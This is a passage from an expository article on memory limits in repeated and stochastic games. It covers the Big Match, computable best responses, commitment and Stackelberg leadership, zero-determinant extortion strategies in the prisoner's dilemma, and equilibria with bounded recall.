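In 1981, Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman extended the result to every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions. In their strategy, player 1 plays each round as if payoffs were discounted, using Shapley's stationary strategy for the current discount factor. Player 1 adjusts that factor to be more patient after high payoffs and less patient after low ones.

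### How little memory is enough

The difference m can be almost as large as the number of rounds played, so the number of memory states Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy uses by round n grows in proportion to n. Mertens and Neyman's strategy needs about as many. Later authors reduced this number by letting the memory change at random.

In *The Big Match in Small Space*, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký (2016) had player 1 sample player 2's moves at random, apply a counting strategy to the sample, and continue safely in the other rounds. With probability close to 1, the number of states used by round n is at most a fixed power of log n. If the running average only needs to return near 1/2 again and again, rather than stay there, the number of states can grow arbitrarily slowly. However, the player must use very small probabilities, and Hansen et al. prove that this is close to unavoidable.

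*The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* reduces the memory to two states, provided that player 1 also knows the date. The strategy divides play into blocks whose length grows like the logarithm of the block's number. Player 1 begins each block in an "alert" state, in which it may stop. It stays alert after a move to the left, but after each move to the right it switches with probability 1 − (1 − ε)² to a "calm" state, in which it continues until the block ends.

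The clock sets the odds of stopping in the alert state. If player 1 never became calm, its chance of stopping in round j of a block of s rounds would be ε(1 − ε)^(s − j), which rises by a factor of 1/(1 − ε) each round. Each move to the right multiplies the chance that player 1 is still alert by (1 − ε)². Together, these give a chance of stopping in a given round of

ε(1 − ε)^(s − 1 + m),

where m is now the number of moves to the right minus the number to the left so far in the block. Each move to the left therefore makes stopping more likely and each move to the right makes it less likely, as in Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy. Player 1 never stores m, because the odds of being alert already reflect it.

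Since player 1 starts over in each block, it could also play this strategy with the date and a window whose length grows like log n. The date and a window of fixed length are not enough. In 2021, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman proved in *Absorbing games with a clock and two bits of memory* that a clock and three memory states are enough in every absorbing game, a game in which play can leave only one of the game's states. But as with the biased coins, a clock is itself a form of memory that grows with time.

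The two-state strategy works only if player 2 cannot see whether player 1 is alert. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025) prove in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* that in the Big Match, any finite memory that player 2 can see is worthless to player 1, even with a clock. The proof extends the earlier argument about strategies that depend only on the date. Player 2 first plans to always move right. If player 1 would still earn much against this plan in late rounds, player 1 must often be in a memory state where it hardly ever stops, and player 2 can revise the plan to move left in that state. Player 2 can repeat the revision, but each round has only finitely many memory states to revise. Drawing one plan at random from a long enough list of revisions therefore holds player 1's average payoff close to 0.

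Player 2 can work out a deterministic machine's state from the moves, so finite memory that player 1 updates without randomising also guarantees nothing. Without a clock, deterministic memory in the Big Match must grow at least in proportion to n to guarantee anything.

If visible memory may grow, much less is enough. The main theorem of the 2025 work is that a player can come within any ε of the value in every zero-sum stochastic game and, with probability close to 1, use a number of memory states that grows only like log n over the first n rounds. The player needs no clock and does not have to hide its memory. The strategy is a version of Mertens and Neyman's in which the counter can take only the values M, γM, γ²M and so on, for some γ slightly above 1. The higher the counter, the less likely it is to move in a given round, so on average it rises and falls as an exact counter would. At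 value s, the player uses Shapley's strategy for the discount factor 1 − 1/(s ln² s).

| Games covered | States used by round n | Clock | Must the memory be hidden? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Match | Proportional to n | No | No | Blackwell and Ferguson |
| All stochastic games | Proportional to n | No | No | Mertens and Neyman |
| Absorbing games | A power of log n | No | Yes | Hansen and colleagues, 2016 |
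| Big Match | 2 | Yes | Yes | Hansen and colleagues, 2023 |
| Absorbing games | 3 | Yes | Yes | Hansen and colleagues, 2021 |
| All stochastic games | Proportional to log n | No | No | Hansen and colleagues, 2025 |

It is still unknown whether a clock and a finite hidden memory are enough in every stochastic game, and whether visible memory could grow more slowly than log n. The 2025 results also apply to games with several players whose interests are not opposed, if one treats the other players as a single opponent. They are therefore relevant to how much memory a player needs to secure its minimum payoff in the folk theorem.

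### Programs with no computable best response

Suppose the player knows the opponent's strategy, but that strategy is a program with unlimited storage. Such a program can be modeled as a Turing machine, and a strategy is called computable if a Turing machine can work out the next move from any history. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that when payoffs are long-run averages, some computable strategies have a best response but no computable one. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved the same for discounted payoffs. If the opponent instead uses a finite automaton, a Turing machine can always find a best response.

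The gift game from earlier, in which the player moves left or right and earns 1 for each gift, illustrates the idea. Every computer program can be given a number. When a program receives its own number as input, it either prints 0 and halts, prints something else and halts, or runs for ever. The opponent treats the player's move in round n as a guess about program n, with left meaning that it prints 0 and right that it prints something else. In round n the opponent runs each of the first n programs on its own number for n steps. It gives a gift in every round until one of these runs reveals a wrong guess, and then withholds gifts for ever. If a program never halts, neither guess about it stops the gifts.

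A player who never guesses wrongly gets a gift in every round, so a best response exists. If a program could play it, someone could write a program D that takes any number n, works out the player's move in round n, and prints 1 if the move is left and 0 if it is right. D always halts, so it prints either 1 or 0 when given its own number, d. If it prints 1, the player moved left in round d and wrongly guessed that D prints 0. If it prints 0, the player moved right and wrongly guessed that D prints something else. Every program therefore guesses wrongly in some round, and the opponent eventually detects the mistake.

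The opponent's power creates this problem under either payoff criterion, but the criterion determines how much the player loses. With long-run averages, every program gets 0 and the best response gets 1. With δ = 0.9, a program that contains the correct guesses for the first 50 rounds gets at least about 0.995, and a longer list can bring it arbitrarily close to 1. This agrees with the earlier point that a player who discounts can always find a nearly optimal reply.

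In the prisoner's dilemma, guessing by cooperating or defecting is harder to arrange because the two moves have different immediate payoffs. When payoffs are long-run averages, one solution is to make the guessing rounds so rare that they don't affect the average. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) uses this idea to show exactly which two-player games have a computable strategy to which best responses exist but none is computable. A game has such a strategy exactly when the player's highest payoff in the stage game exceeds the lowest payoff the opponent can hold the player to if the player sees the opponent's move first. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition. Matching pennies does not, because a player who can predict the opponent's next move always wins, and the opponent has no way to punish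 wrong guesses.

The best reply can be uncomputable even when the opponent is rational. Dargaj and Simonsen also find conditions under which the opponent's program is itself a best response to the uncomputable reply, so the two form a Nash equilibrium. Nachbar and Zame had already shown this for a class of discounted games that includes the prisoner's dilemma.

### Opponents with limited time

Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, show that the opponent does not need much computing time. Their opponent chooses each move in polynomial time, which means the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the number of rounds played. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 and the other payoffs are standard. The opponent plays in phases, each twice as long as the last. Each phase is assigned a program, which the opponent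 runs for a set number of steps. If the program correctly predicts a move the player made in an earlier test round, the opponent defects for the whole phase. Otherwise it cooperates for the whole phase.

Any computable strategy is one of the programs on the list. For each of its test rounds, some later phase allows exactly the number of steps the program needs, so the opponent punishes it infinitely often. When a phase ends, it makes up about half of all rounds played so far, and the player gets at most 1 per round during a punishment. The player's average so far thus falls to about (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 or less infinitely often. A player who could always do the opposite of what the listed programs predict would never be punished, and could defect against a cooperator in almost every round for an average of 4. No program can do this, so every computable reply gets at least 1.5 less per round than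 this player.

Fortnow and Whang also construct an opponent with no best response at all. A simplified version uses the gift game. The opponent withholds gifts while the player moves left. After the player has moved left n times and then moved right, it gives a gift in each later round with probability n/(n + 1). Moving left one more time before moving right always raises the long-run average, but moving left forever earns nothing. There is no best response because the long-run average ignores delay. With δ = 0.9, delay lowers the payoff, and the player does best by moving left exactly three times before moving right.

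A finite machine can cause the same difficulty if it changes state at random and the player can't see the result. In Fortnow and Whang's matching pennies example, the player has to show tails until the machine has moved to a favourable state, then show heads for ever. Showing tails k times before switching gives an expected long-run average of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so waiting longer is always better, but never switching to heads gives −1. This does not contradict the theorem of Levínský and colleagues, in which the player can always work out the machine's state.

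When the player does not know which program it faces, the stage game matters as much as the opponent's computing power. In matching pennies, a player can eventually win every round against any deterministic polynomial-time opponent. It goes through a list of all such programs, assuming that the opponent uses the first and moving on to the next after each loss, until it reaches the right one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can need a very long time to learn how to play against even a finite automaton. A machine with n states can defect until the player enters a secret sequence of n − 1 moves, and then cooperate for as long as the player defects. However the player searches, some sequence will not appear in the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds, which is more than a million for a machine with 21 states.

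### Opponents with limited space

Chen, Tang and Wang (2017) object in *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* that general Turing machines are unrealistic because they can use unlimited time and storage. An earlier short version by Chen and Tang (2015), under the same title, considers limits on time and on storage in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. If the opponent is a polynomial-time program, deciding whether any reply earns at least a given payoff is NP-complete. The proof resembles the earlier proof for many types of opponent, except that a single program checks all the clauses.

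Chen and Tang model space limits with programs that keep N bits. In each round, the program turns these bits and the other player's last move into N new bits and a move of its own, without using any more storage. A strategy's size is the storage it needs plus the length of its program. Finding the best response to such an opponent is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial storage.

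The best response can also need more space than the opponent has. Chen and Tang prove that for any constant c, some opponent of size S in a game of n rounds has no best response smaller than c(S + log n). The proof assumes that some problems can be solved in linear space only by a machine that can guess.

Chen and Tang's result is consistent with the theorem that a player needs no more memory than a limited-memory opponent. To reply optimally, the player needs to remember only the opponent's N bits and the round number, which takes about N + log₂ n bits. But the player must also work out the best move from this information, and a table of answers could have an entry for each of the 2ᴺ possible settings of the bits in every round. An automaton's size is its number of states, which excludes the work of computing its transitions and moves. Chen and Tang count that work, so the extra space in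 their result is used to calculate the reply, not to remember more of the past.

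## Gains and losses from committing to simple strategies

A player with unlimited recall can gain by restricting itself to simple strategies only if the other players can react to the restriction. If their strategies are fixed, the player cannot gain, because it could already use the simple strategies. It loses nothing by restricting itself to stationary strategies against stationary opponents, but playing without memory against tit-for-tat lowers its payoff at some discount factors.

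A player who commits to simple strategies can benefit if the opponents see the commitment before choosing their own strategies, because they may then choose differently. But everyone can end up worse off if all the players make the same commitment.

### When every player is stationary

If all the players in a repeated game use stationary strategies, every round has the same expected payoffs, so a player can gain by deviating only if it can gain in a single round. The strategies are therefore in equilibrium exactly when they form a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, however patient the players are. This is true even if a deviating player can use memory, because memory doesn't help against stationary opponents.

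Zhu and Lin observe that this leaves only constant defection in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Each player then gets 1 per round, although patient players with one round of memory could get 3.

Stationary play is less restrictive in a stochastic game, where the state can hold a record of the past. Suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma can see a light that is on at the start and goes out for good after any defection. The light doesn't affect payoffs, but it gives the game two states. Cooperating while the light is on and defecting once it is out is a stationary strategy, and it produces the same play as grim trigger. Two players who use it are in equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2.

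### Committing before the opponent chooses

In Chicken, a player may benefit from a restriction that the opponent can see. The game is named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve. The table gives one player's payoffs.

| Player's own move | Other player swerves | Other player dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3 | 1 |
| Dare | 4 | 0 |

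The stage game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and gets 4 while the other swerves and gets 1. In the third, each player dares or swerves with equal probability and gets 2 on average. If one player visibly commits to daring in every round, the other does best to swerve in every round, because swerving gives 1 and daring gives 0. The commitment selects the stage-game equilibrium that the committed player likes best. The folk theorem would also allow two patient players to get 3 each.

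The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed commitment of this kind in 1934. In a Stackelberg (or leadership) game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding.

Committing to a stationary strategy gains the leader nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. The follower defects however likely the leader is to cooperate, so the leader can do no better than defect too. To make the follower cooperate, the leader has to reward cooperation later, which takes memory, or pay for it, which doesn't. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies leaders who can also commit to payments that depend on the outcome. In a single round of the standard prisoner's dilemma, such a leader could defect and promise the follower 1.01 for cooperating. The follower would then get 1.01 by cooperating and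 1 by defecting, and the leader would keep 3.99.

### How a limited player can exploit an unlimited one

In a repeated game, a player with little memory can sometimes gain from committing to a simple strategy, at the expense of a player with no limits. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied a player who must use a finite automaton against an opponent who may use any strategy. They required the automaton to be connected, meaning that from each state, some sequence of the opponent's moves leads to every other state. They proved that the unlimited player then has a dominant strategy, one that is a best response to every connected automaton.

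If payoffs are long-run averages, a single strategy can respond well to different machines, because the player can spend any finite number of rounds finding out which one it faces. It can then choose the best response, which is to defect against an opponent who always cooperates and to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

One way to do this is to play in phases. In phase n, the player lists every machine with at most n states, paired with each state it might currently be in. Whenever two entries would respond differently to some sequence of moves, the player tries that sequence and crosses out the entries that don't match the opponent's responses. Eventually, all the remaining entries would respond identically to anything the player does. The player then repeats the most profitable loop of moves against them for a long time before starting phase n + 1. If no entries remain, the opponent's machine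 has more than n states, and the player goes straight to the next phase.

Once n is at least the size of the true machine, the player always identifies it correctly. Later experiments don't lower the player's long-run payoff, provided each period of profitable play is much longer than the experiments that follow it.

The list grows very quickly with the number of states. There are 64 ways to assign actions and transitions to a two-state machine for the prisoner's dilemma, and about 10²³ ways for a ten-state machine. Fortnow and Whang note that Gilboa and Samet's strategy needs a number of rounds exponential in the size of the machine. In the prisoner's dilemma no strategy can avoid this, because the machine may cooperate only after a secret sequence of moves. With discounting, losses during experiments lower the player's overall payoff, so the strategy is nearly optimal only when δ is close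 enough to 1 for the machine in question.

The dominant strategy makes the unlimited player predictable, so the limited player can work out how the game will end for each machine it might use and choose the one that gives it the best outcome. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail".

In Chicken, the limited player can choose a machine with one state that always dares. The unlimited player learns by experimenting that the machine will dare whatever it does, so it swerves in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The machine's average payoff is 4 and the unlimited player's is 1. Threatening to keep daring until the machine swerves would not help the unlimited player, because a machine with one state cannot respond to threats.

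### Why the machine must be connected

Without connectedness, the unlimited player may have no dominant strategy, because an experiment can permanently lower its payoff. Suppose the opponent in the standard prisoner's dilemma might be using either grim trigger or a second machine. The second machine cooperates in the first round, then cooperates forever if the player defected in that round and defects forever if the player cooperated.

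| Player's first move | Best average against grim trigger | Best average against the reverse machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 1 | 5 |

No first move is right against both machines, and the player learns which one it faces only after it can no longer undo a wrong move. Neither machine is connected, because each has a state that it can never leave. Tit-for-tat is connected, since the player can always return it to cooperation by cooperating once.

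Fortnow and Whang call machines like grim trigger "vengeful" and handle them by adding a grace period. They compare a strategy only with others that make the same moves during some finite opening stretch, so early mistakes do not count against it. By this weaker standard, a single strategy is optimal against all finite automata. It first steers the machine into a group of states that the machine can never leave. Every state in that group can be reached from every other, so the player can then learn and exploit the machine as before.

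### Zero-sum games

A limited player cannot use this kind of blackmail in a zero-sum game, because whatever it gains the other player loses. Gilboa and Samet prove that the unlimited player can push any finite automaton, connected or not, down to its security level, which is the most a deterministic machine can guarantee when its opponent knows its next move. Connectedness is unnecessary because the unlimited player only needs to predict each move and make the most damaging reply, not steer the machine.

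The security level in matching pennies is −1, so the machine eventually loses every round. A player who could toss a coin in each round would average 0. Being limited to a deterministic machine is therefore a serious handicap here, though it is an advantage in Chicken.

The unlimited player can also learn much faster in matching pennies than in the prisoner's dilemma. Fortnow and Whang give a strategy that needs only polynomially many rounds in the number of the machine's states. Each state has one winning reply, and a wrong guess immediately loses the round, so the machine cannot require a long sequence of moves before giving a better payoff.

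The strategy repeats a fixed test sequence, uses the responses to guess the machine's current state, and builds a list of winning moves for each guess. If a listed move loses, two states must have given the same responses to the test, and the player lengthens the sequence to tell them apart. A machine with n states has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of states, so the player lengthens the sequence at most that many times for a given n.

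### Extortion with one round of memory

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can commit to a one-memory strategy that enforces a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson discovered these strategies and named them zero-determinant strategies because a determinant equals zero in their proof.

Call the committed player X and the other Y. For each of the four possible results of a round, let v be the share of rounds with that result and p the probability that X cooperates in the next round. Let c be 1 if X cooperated in that result and 0 if X defected. In the long run, X cooperates equally often in one round and in the next, so

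Σ v(p − c) = 0, summed over the four results.

This is true for any strategy of Y. X can now choose the four probabilities so that, for each result,

p − c = φ[(x − 1) − χ(y − 1)],

where x and y are the payoffs to X and Y in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Substituting this into the sum gives a relation between the average payoffs s_X and s_Y:

s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1).

X's surplus over 1, the payoff for mutual defection, is therefore χ times Y's. Press and Dyson call χ the extortion factor. The positive number φ has to be small enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1. For χ = 3, φ can be at most 1/13, and Press and Dyson use half of that, 1/26.

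| Previous round | x − 1 | y − 1 | (x − 1) − 3(y − 1) | Probability that X cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Y can raise its own payoff only by raising X's by three times as much. Y does best by always cooperating. X then cooperates in 7/11 of all rounds, so Y averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91, and X averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. No strategy of Y's does better, however much memory it uses, because no outcome that satisfies the relation gives Y more than 21/11.

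A larger extortion factor gives X more, but leaves Y with less reason to cooperate.

| Extortion factor χ | X's average if Y always cooperates | Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| Limit | 4.33 | 1 |

With χ = 1 and φ = 1/5, the formula gives tit-for-tat, which makes the two averages equal against any opponent.

Some other zero-determinant strategies are equalizers, which can fix Y's average payoff at any value from 1 to 3. For example, if X cooperates with probability 4/5 after mutual cooperation, 1/5 after mutual defection and 2/5 otherwise, Y averages 2 whatever Y does. X cannot fix its own payoff in this way. With a longer memory, X could reward Y for almost any behaviour by switching slowly between strategies that give Y different payoffs. Press and Dyson suggest that X could base Y's payoff on an arbitrary property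 of Y's last 1,000 moves.

### When the opponent refuses

Press and Dyson distinguish between opponents who only try to increase their own payoff and opponents who think about why X plays as it does. They simulated the first kind as a Y that repeatedly made small changes to its strategy, each raising its payoff. X used a fixed strategy with χ = 5. In all ten of the runs they show, Y ended up cooperating fully, and X got the maximum of 3.94. They found the same in many more runs, but did not prove that it always happens.

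If Y believes that X can change its strategy, Y may refuse to cooperate. If Y always defects against the strategy with χ = 3, both players eventually average 1 per round. Compared with always cooperating, this lowers Y's average payoff by 0.91 and X's by 2.73, three times as much, so Y may hope that X will give in and offer better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. If X will not change its strategy, however, Y lowers its own payoff by refusing and gets no better terms in return.

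If both players know about zero-determinant strategies, they can also agree that each will fix the other's payoff at 3. Neither can then gain by defecting, since neither can influence its own payoff.

### Extortion in evolving populations

Extortion works less well when strategies spread through a population according to their payoffs, because successful extortioners increasingly meet each other. Two players who use the strategy with χ = 3 each demand a surplus three times the other's. Both can get this only if neither has any surplus, so both average 1.

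In a large population made up almost entirely of extortioners, a player who always cooperates averages 1.91, while the extortioners average about 1 against each other. Cooperators therefore spread. Once they are common, extortioners do better again, because they average 3.73 against a cooperator, while two cooperators get 3 each. With only these two strategies, the population settles at 4/9 extortioners and 5/9 cooperators, and everyone averages about 2.5. Tit-for-tat can displace extortioners altogether, because it also averages 1 against them but gets 3 against itself.

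Generous zero-determinant strategies avoid the problem. They use the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation as their reference point, instead of the 1 for mutual defection. They enforce the relation 3 − s_X = χ(3 − s_Y), where s_X is the player's own payoff, s_Y is the opponent's, and χ is above 1. If payoffs fall below 3, the player using the strategy therefore loses more than the opponent, but two such players cooperate and get 3 each. When all strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma can arise, selection disproportionately favours generous ones.

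*The Art of War* (2015) reports that some zero-determinant strategies did very well in a computer tournament run by Stewart and Plotkin, but that Adami and Hintze showed such strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations unless players can recognise their opponents' type. Tournament results also depend heavily on the entrants. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) analysed 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that performed well in all of them.

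### The best machine to commit to

The limit of 4.33 on extortion applies to every strategy a leader could commit to in the standard prisoner's dilemma, whatever its memory. A follower that plays a best response gets at least 1, since it can always defect. The leader therefore has to choose how often each pair of moves occurs so as to maximise its own average while leaving the follower at least 1. In the best mix, both players cooperate in a third of rounds and only the leader defects in the rest, which gives the leader 3 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3 = 13/3 and the follower exactly 1. The leader has to settle for slightly less to give the follower a definite reason to comply.

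Zuo and Tang (2015), in *Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games*, give a linear program that finds the best machine for a leader when the follower also uses a machine. A linear program has a linear objective and linear constraints, and computers can solve it efficiently. Zuo and Tang give two efficient ways to carry it out and also cover machines that randomise or have infinitely many states.

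A connected machine with 16 states comes close to the limit in the prisoner's dilemma. It repeats a cycle of three defections and two cooperations for as long as the follower cooperates. If the follower defects, the machine defects for the next 11 rounds and then restarts the cycle. A follower who always cooperates averages 1.2 per round. The best way to cheat is to cooperate for four rounds and defect in the fifth, which earns 0 + 0 + 0 + 3 + 5 + 11 = 19 over 16 rounds, including the punishment, or an average of 1.19. The follower therefore does best to cooperate, and the leader averages 4.2.

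| Leader's commitment | Leader's average | Follower's average |
|---|---|---|
| Best stationary strategy (always defect) | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 |
| Extortion with χ = 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Machine with 16 states | 4.20 | 1.20 |
| Limit for any strategy | 4.33 | 1 |

With one round of memory, a leader who may randomise can get as close to the limit as they like by using a large enough extortion factor. Most of the benefit of memory to a leader in this game therefore comes from remembering the previous round.

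Commitment also helps when both players know which round is the last. If a leader commits to grim trigger for 100 rounds, the follower cooperates in the first 99 and defects only in the last, so the leader gets 297 instead of the 100 it would get under backward induction. Kearns and colleagues (2023) give efficient algorithms for finding nearly optimal commitments in two-player games of known length. In many games, the leader does much better on average than by committing to a single-round strategy. Both the leader's strategies and the follower's best responses are simple automata. With three players, even approximating the leader's best payoff is computationally hard.

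Zuo and Tang also show that a leader with more memory than the follower can work out the follower's machine by brute force and exploit it. This reverses the blackmail in Gilboa and Samet's work, where the unlimited player responds to a machine the other has already chosen. The order of commitment can thus matter more than the amount of memory. In Chicken, if an unlimited player commits first to always daring, the limited player can do no better than choose a machine that always swerves.

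### What makes a commitment believable

A commitment influences opponents only if they know about it. Ariel Rubinstein's book chapter *Computability Constraints in Games* discusses this using a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Each player gets 2 from the outcome it prefers, 1 from the outcome the other prefers, and nothing if they fail to coordinate. If player 1 knows that player 2 always insists on its preferred outcome, player 1 should give in. If player 2 insists only against players it considers weak, player 1 also has to guess whether player 2 considers it weak.

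Rubinstein also considers players who can read a full description of each other, as if it were "written on his forehead". Even this does not settle who gives way, because if each player tries to calculate the other's move before choosing its own, the calculation never ends. A commitment ends it only if one player's choice doesn't depend on the other's.

The opponent must also believe that the player will not change its mind later. This is relatively easy to believe in Chicken, because once the other player always swerves, a player who always dares gets 4 and would get only 3 by swerving. Extortion is harder to believe. Against a Y who always cooperates, X gets 3.73 by following the strategy with χ = 3 but could get 5 by always defecting, so the two strategies are not in equilibrium. Y could discourage X from switching by threatening to defect if X takes more than the agreed share, but a Y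 who watches X this closely can also demand better terms.

A player can make a commitment more credible by becoming unable to respond. Thomas Schelling's example, quoted in *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, is a firm that hands the debts it is owed to a collection agency, so that the debtors' pleas and threats no longer reach it. A machine with one state has the same advantage, since it can't react to anything. Schelling notes that the target of a threat can also benefit from commitment: a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim, because a blackmailer has nothing to gain from someone who will not pay.

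Even a player who has made no commitment can benefit if the opponent thinks it might have made one. Suppose the opponent in Chicken initially believes there is a 1 per cent chance of facing a machine that always dares, and cares only about the current round. It should swerve whenever it expects the other side to dare with probability above 1/2. Each time the opponent puts that probability below 1/2 and the other side dares, Bayes' rule more than doubles its probability that it is facing the machine. After six such rounds that probability is above 64 per cent, and the opponent swerves from then on. An uncommitted player can therefore get the machine's payoff of 4 in all but at most six rounds by daring every time. A patient opponent may hold out longer, because by daring it may learn whether the other side will ever swerve.

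## Short-memory equilibria that no amount of extra memory can upset

A committed player keeps to a strategy even if another would earn more. In a Nash equilibrium nobody needs to commit, because no player can earn more by switching alone. When everyone uses a K-memory strategy, the best-response theorem makes equilibrium easier to check, because if no player gains by switching to another K-memory strategy, none gains by switching to any other strategy.

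### Why these equilibria exist for every K

Zhu and Lin prove that every stochastic game with discounted payoffs has such an equilibrium for every K, provided the players may randomise at every move. The quickest proof enlarges the state to the pair (H, S), where H is the window of the last K rounds and S is the current state. A stationary strategy in the enlarged game is then a K-memory strategy in the original game. The enlarged game is still finite, so it has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, by a theorem that Fink and Takahashi proved in 1964. By the best-response theorem, no player can gain from a longer memory. The strategies are best responses after every history, including those that arise only through mistakes, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect.

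Zhu and Lin give a direct proof instead, similar to Nash's proof for one-round games. Start with any K-memory strategies. For each window and state, let v be a player's expected payoff from following its strategy, and let Q(a) be its expected payoff from taking action a now and following the strategy afterwards. The gain from a is g(a) = max(0, Q(a) − v). Each player then shifts probability towards the actions that offer a gain:

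new π(a) = (π(a) + g(a)) / (1 + Σ g(b)), summed over all actions b.

This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one combination of strategies unchanged. All the gains must be zero at that combination. Since v is the average of Q over the actions the player uses, at least one of those actions has Q(a) ≤ v and offers no gain. If any other action offered a gain, the denominator would exceed 1 and the rule would lower the first action's probability, but the rule leaves these strategies unchanged. Since there are no gains in any window, the strategies satisfy the Bellman equation and each is a best response.

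The existence theorem is weaker than it may seem. A stationary strategy is also a K-memory strategy for every K, so the stationary equilibrium of the original game is enough to prove the theorem. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, for example, constant defection is an equilibrium for every K. The theorem does not establish whether longer memory adds better equilibria.

Longer memory can't remove any equilibrium payoffs, however. Zhu and Lin note that the payoffs of an equilibrium with memory K are also equilibrium payoffs for every larger K, because the players can go on ignoring the older rounds. Renault, Scarsini and Tomala, in *A Minority Game with Bounded Recall*, prove the same for pure strategies and long-run averages when players see only a public signal of each round and base their play on nothing else. (If players also use private information, an equilibrium may depend on the memory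 cap.)

However long a finite memory is, some equilibrium payoffs may require unlimited memory. Renault and colleagues give the example of a signal that is always blank. In Chicken, two players with unlimited memory could count rounds and take turns daring, for an average of 2.5 each. With a finite window and no clock, every round looks the same once the window is full. In a pure equilibrium, one player dares in every round from then on and averages 4, while the other averages 1.

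### Existence without discounting

The existence proof relies on discounting to make payoffs change continuously with the strategies. With long-run averages, a tiny change in a strategy can change payoffs a lot. In the Big Match, for example, stopping with a very small probability is very different from never stopping. That game has no equilibrium in which player 1 has a finite window, because player 1 can get at least about 1/2 against any fixed strategy of player 2, but player 2 can hold any finite-window strategy to almost 0.

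Computer scientists study a related question in games on graphs, where the players move a token between positions and whoever controls the current position chooses the next one. Each player wins or loses depending on the token's path. Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026), in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*, prove that a subgame-perfect equilibrium in memoryless strategies always exists if each player has one of three kinds of goal. A player may want the token to reach a target, to stay within a safe area, or to visit infinitely often a set of positions that counts as winning for that player. For the third kind, either all subsets or all supersets of each winning set must also be winning. With more complicated goals about which positions are visited infinitely often, a game may have no memoryless equilibrium.

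Memoryless players sometimes have to randomise. In an example by Alluwaym and colleagues, six players stand in a circle and pass a token to either neighbour. Three of the players, alternating around the circle, want the token to travel beyond their own two neighbours at some point, and the other three want it never to leave their neighbourhoods. No choice of fixed directions is an equilibrium from every starting position. But if everyone chooses a direction by tossing a fair coin, the token eventually visits all six players with probability 1, so those who want it to travel win. None of the others can prevent this alone, because whichever neighbour receives the token passes it onwards half the time.

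These results assume that chance never moves the token. If chance can move it, memoryless equilibria may not exist, even when the players only want to reach targets or stay in safe areas.

### Equilibria of the standard prisoner's dilemma

The two simplest equilibria are constant defection and, if δ is at least 1/2, the one-round version of grim trigger. Both are subgame perfect. After a defection, two players who use grim trigger defect forever, and neither can restore cooperation alone.

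Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability q. Too much forgiveness invites exploitation. An opponent needs to remember only its own last move, so it has three options to compare. With long-run averages, constant cooperation gives 3 and constant defection gives

5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q.

An opponent that alternates between cooperation and defection gets 5 when it defects, because generous tit-for-tat is responding to its previous cooperation. It gets 3q on average when it cooperates, so its overall average is (5 + 3q)/2. Alternating beats constant cooperation when q > 1/3, whereas constant defection beats it only when q > 1/2. The largest safe forgiveness rate is therefore 1/3, compared with 2/3 in the donation game.

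With discounting, alternation starting with defection is worth (5 + 3δq)/(1 + δ), so the condition becomes

q ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ).

Constant defection gives the weaker condition q ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ).

| Discount factor | Largest safe forgiveness rate |
|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Long-run average | 1/3 |

At δ = 2/3 the player can't afford to forgive at all, which leaves ordinary tit-for-tat.

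Forgiveness makes no difference while both players cooperate, but it helps after a mistake. If one of two players using tit-for-tat defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5. If they instead forgive each defection with probability q = 1/3, they return to mutual cooperation after three rounds on average. Their long-run average is then 3 after any history. Neither player can improve on that, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect when payoffs are long-run averages. With discounting, it is only a Nash equilibrium, because after an accidental mutual defection each player would do better to cooperate immediately, but generous tit-for-tat defects with probability 1 − q.

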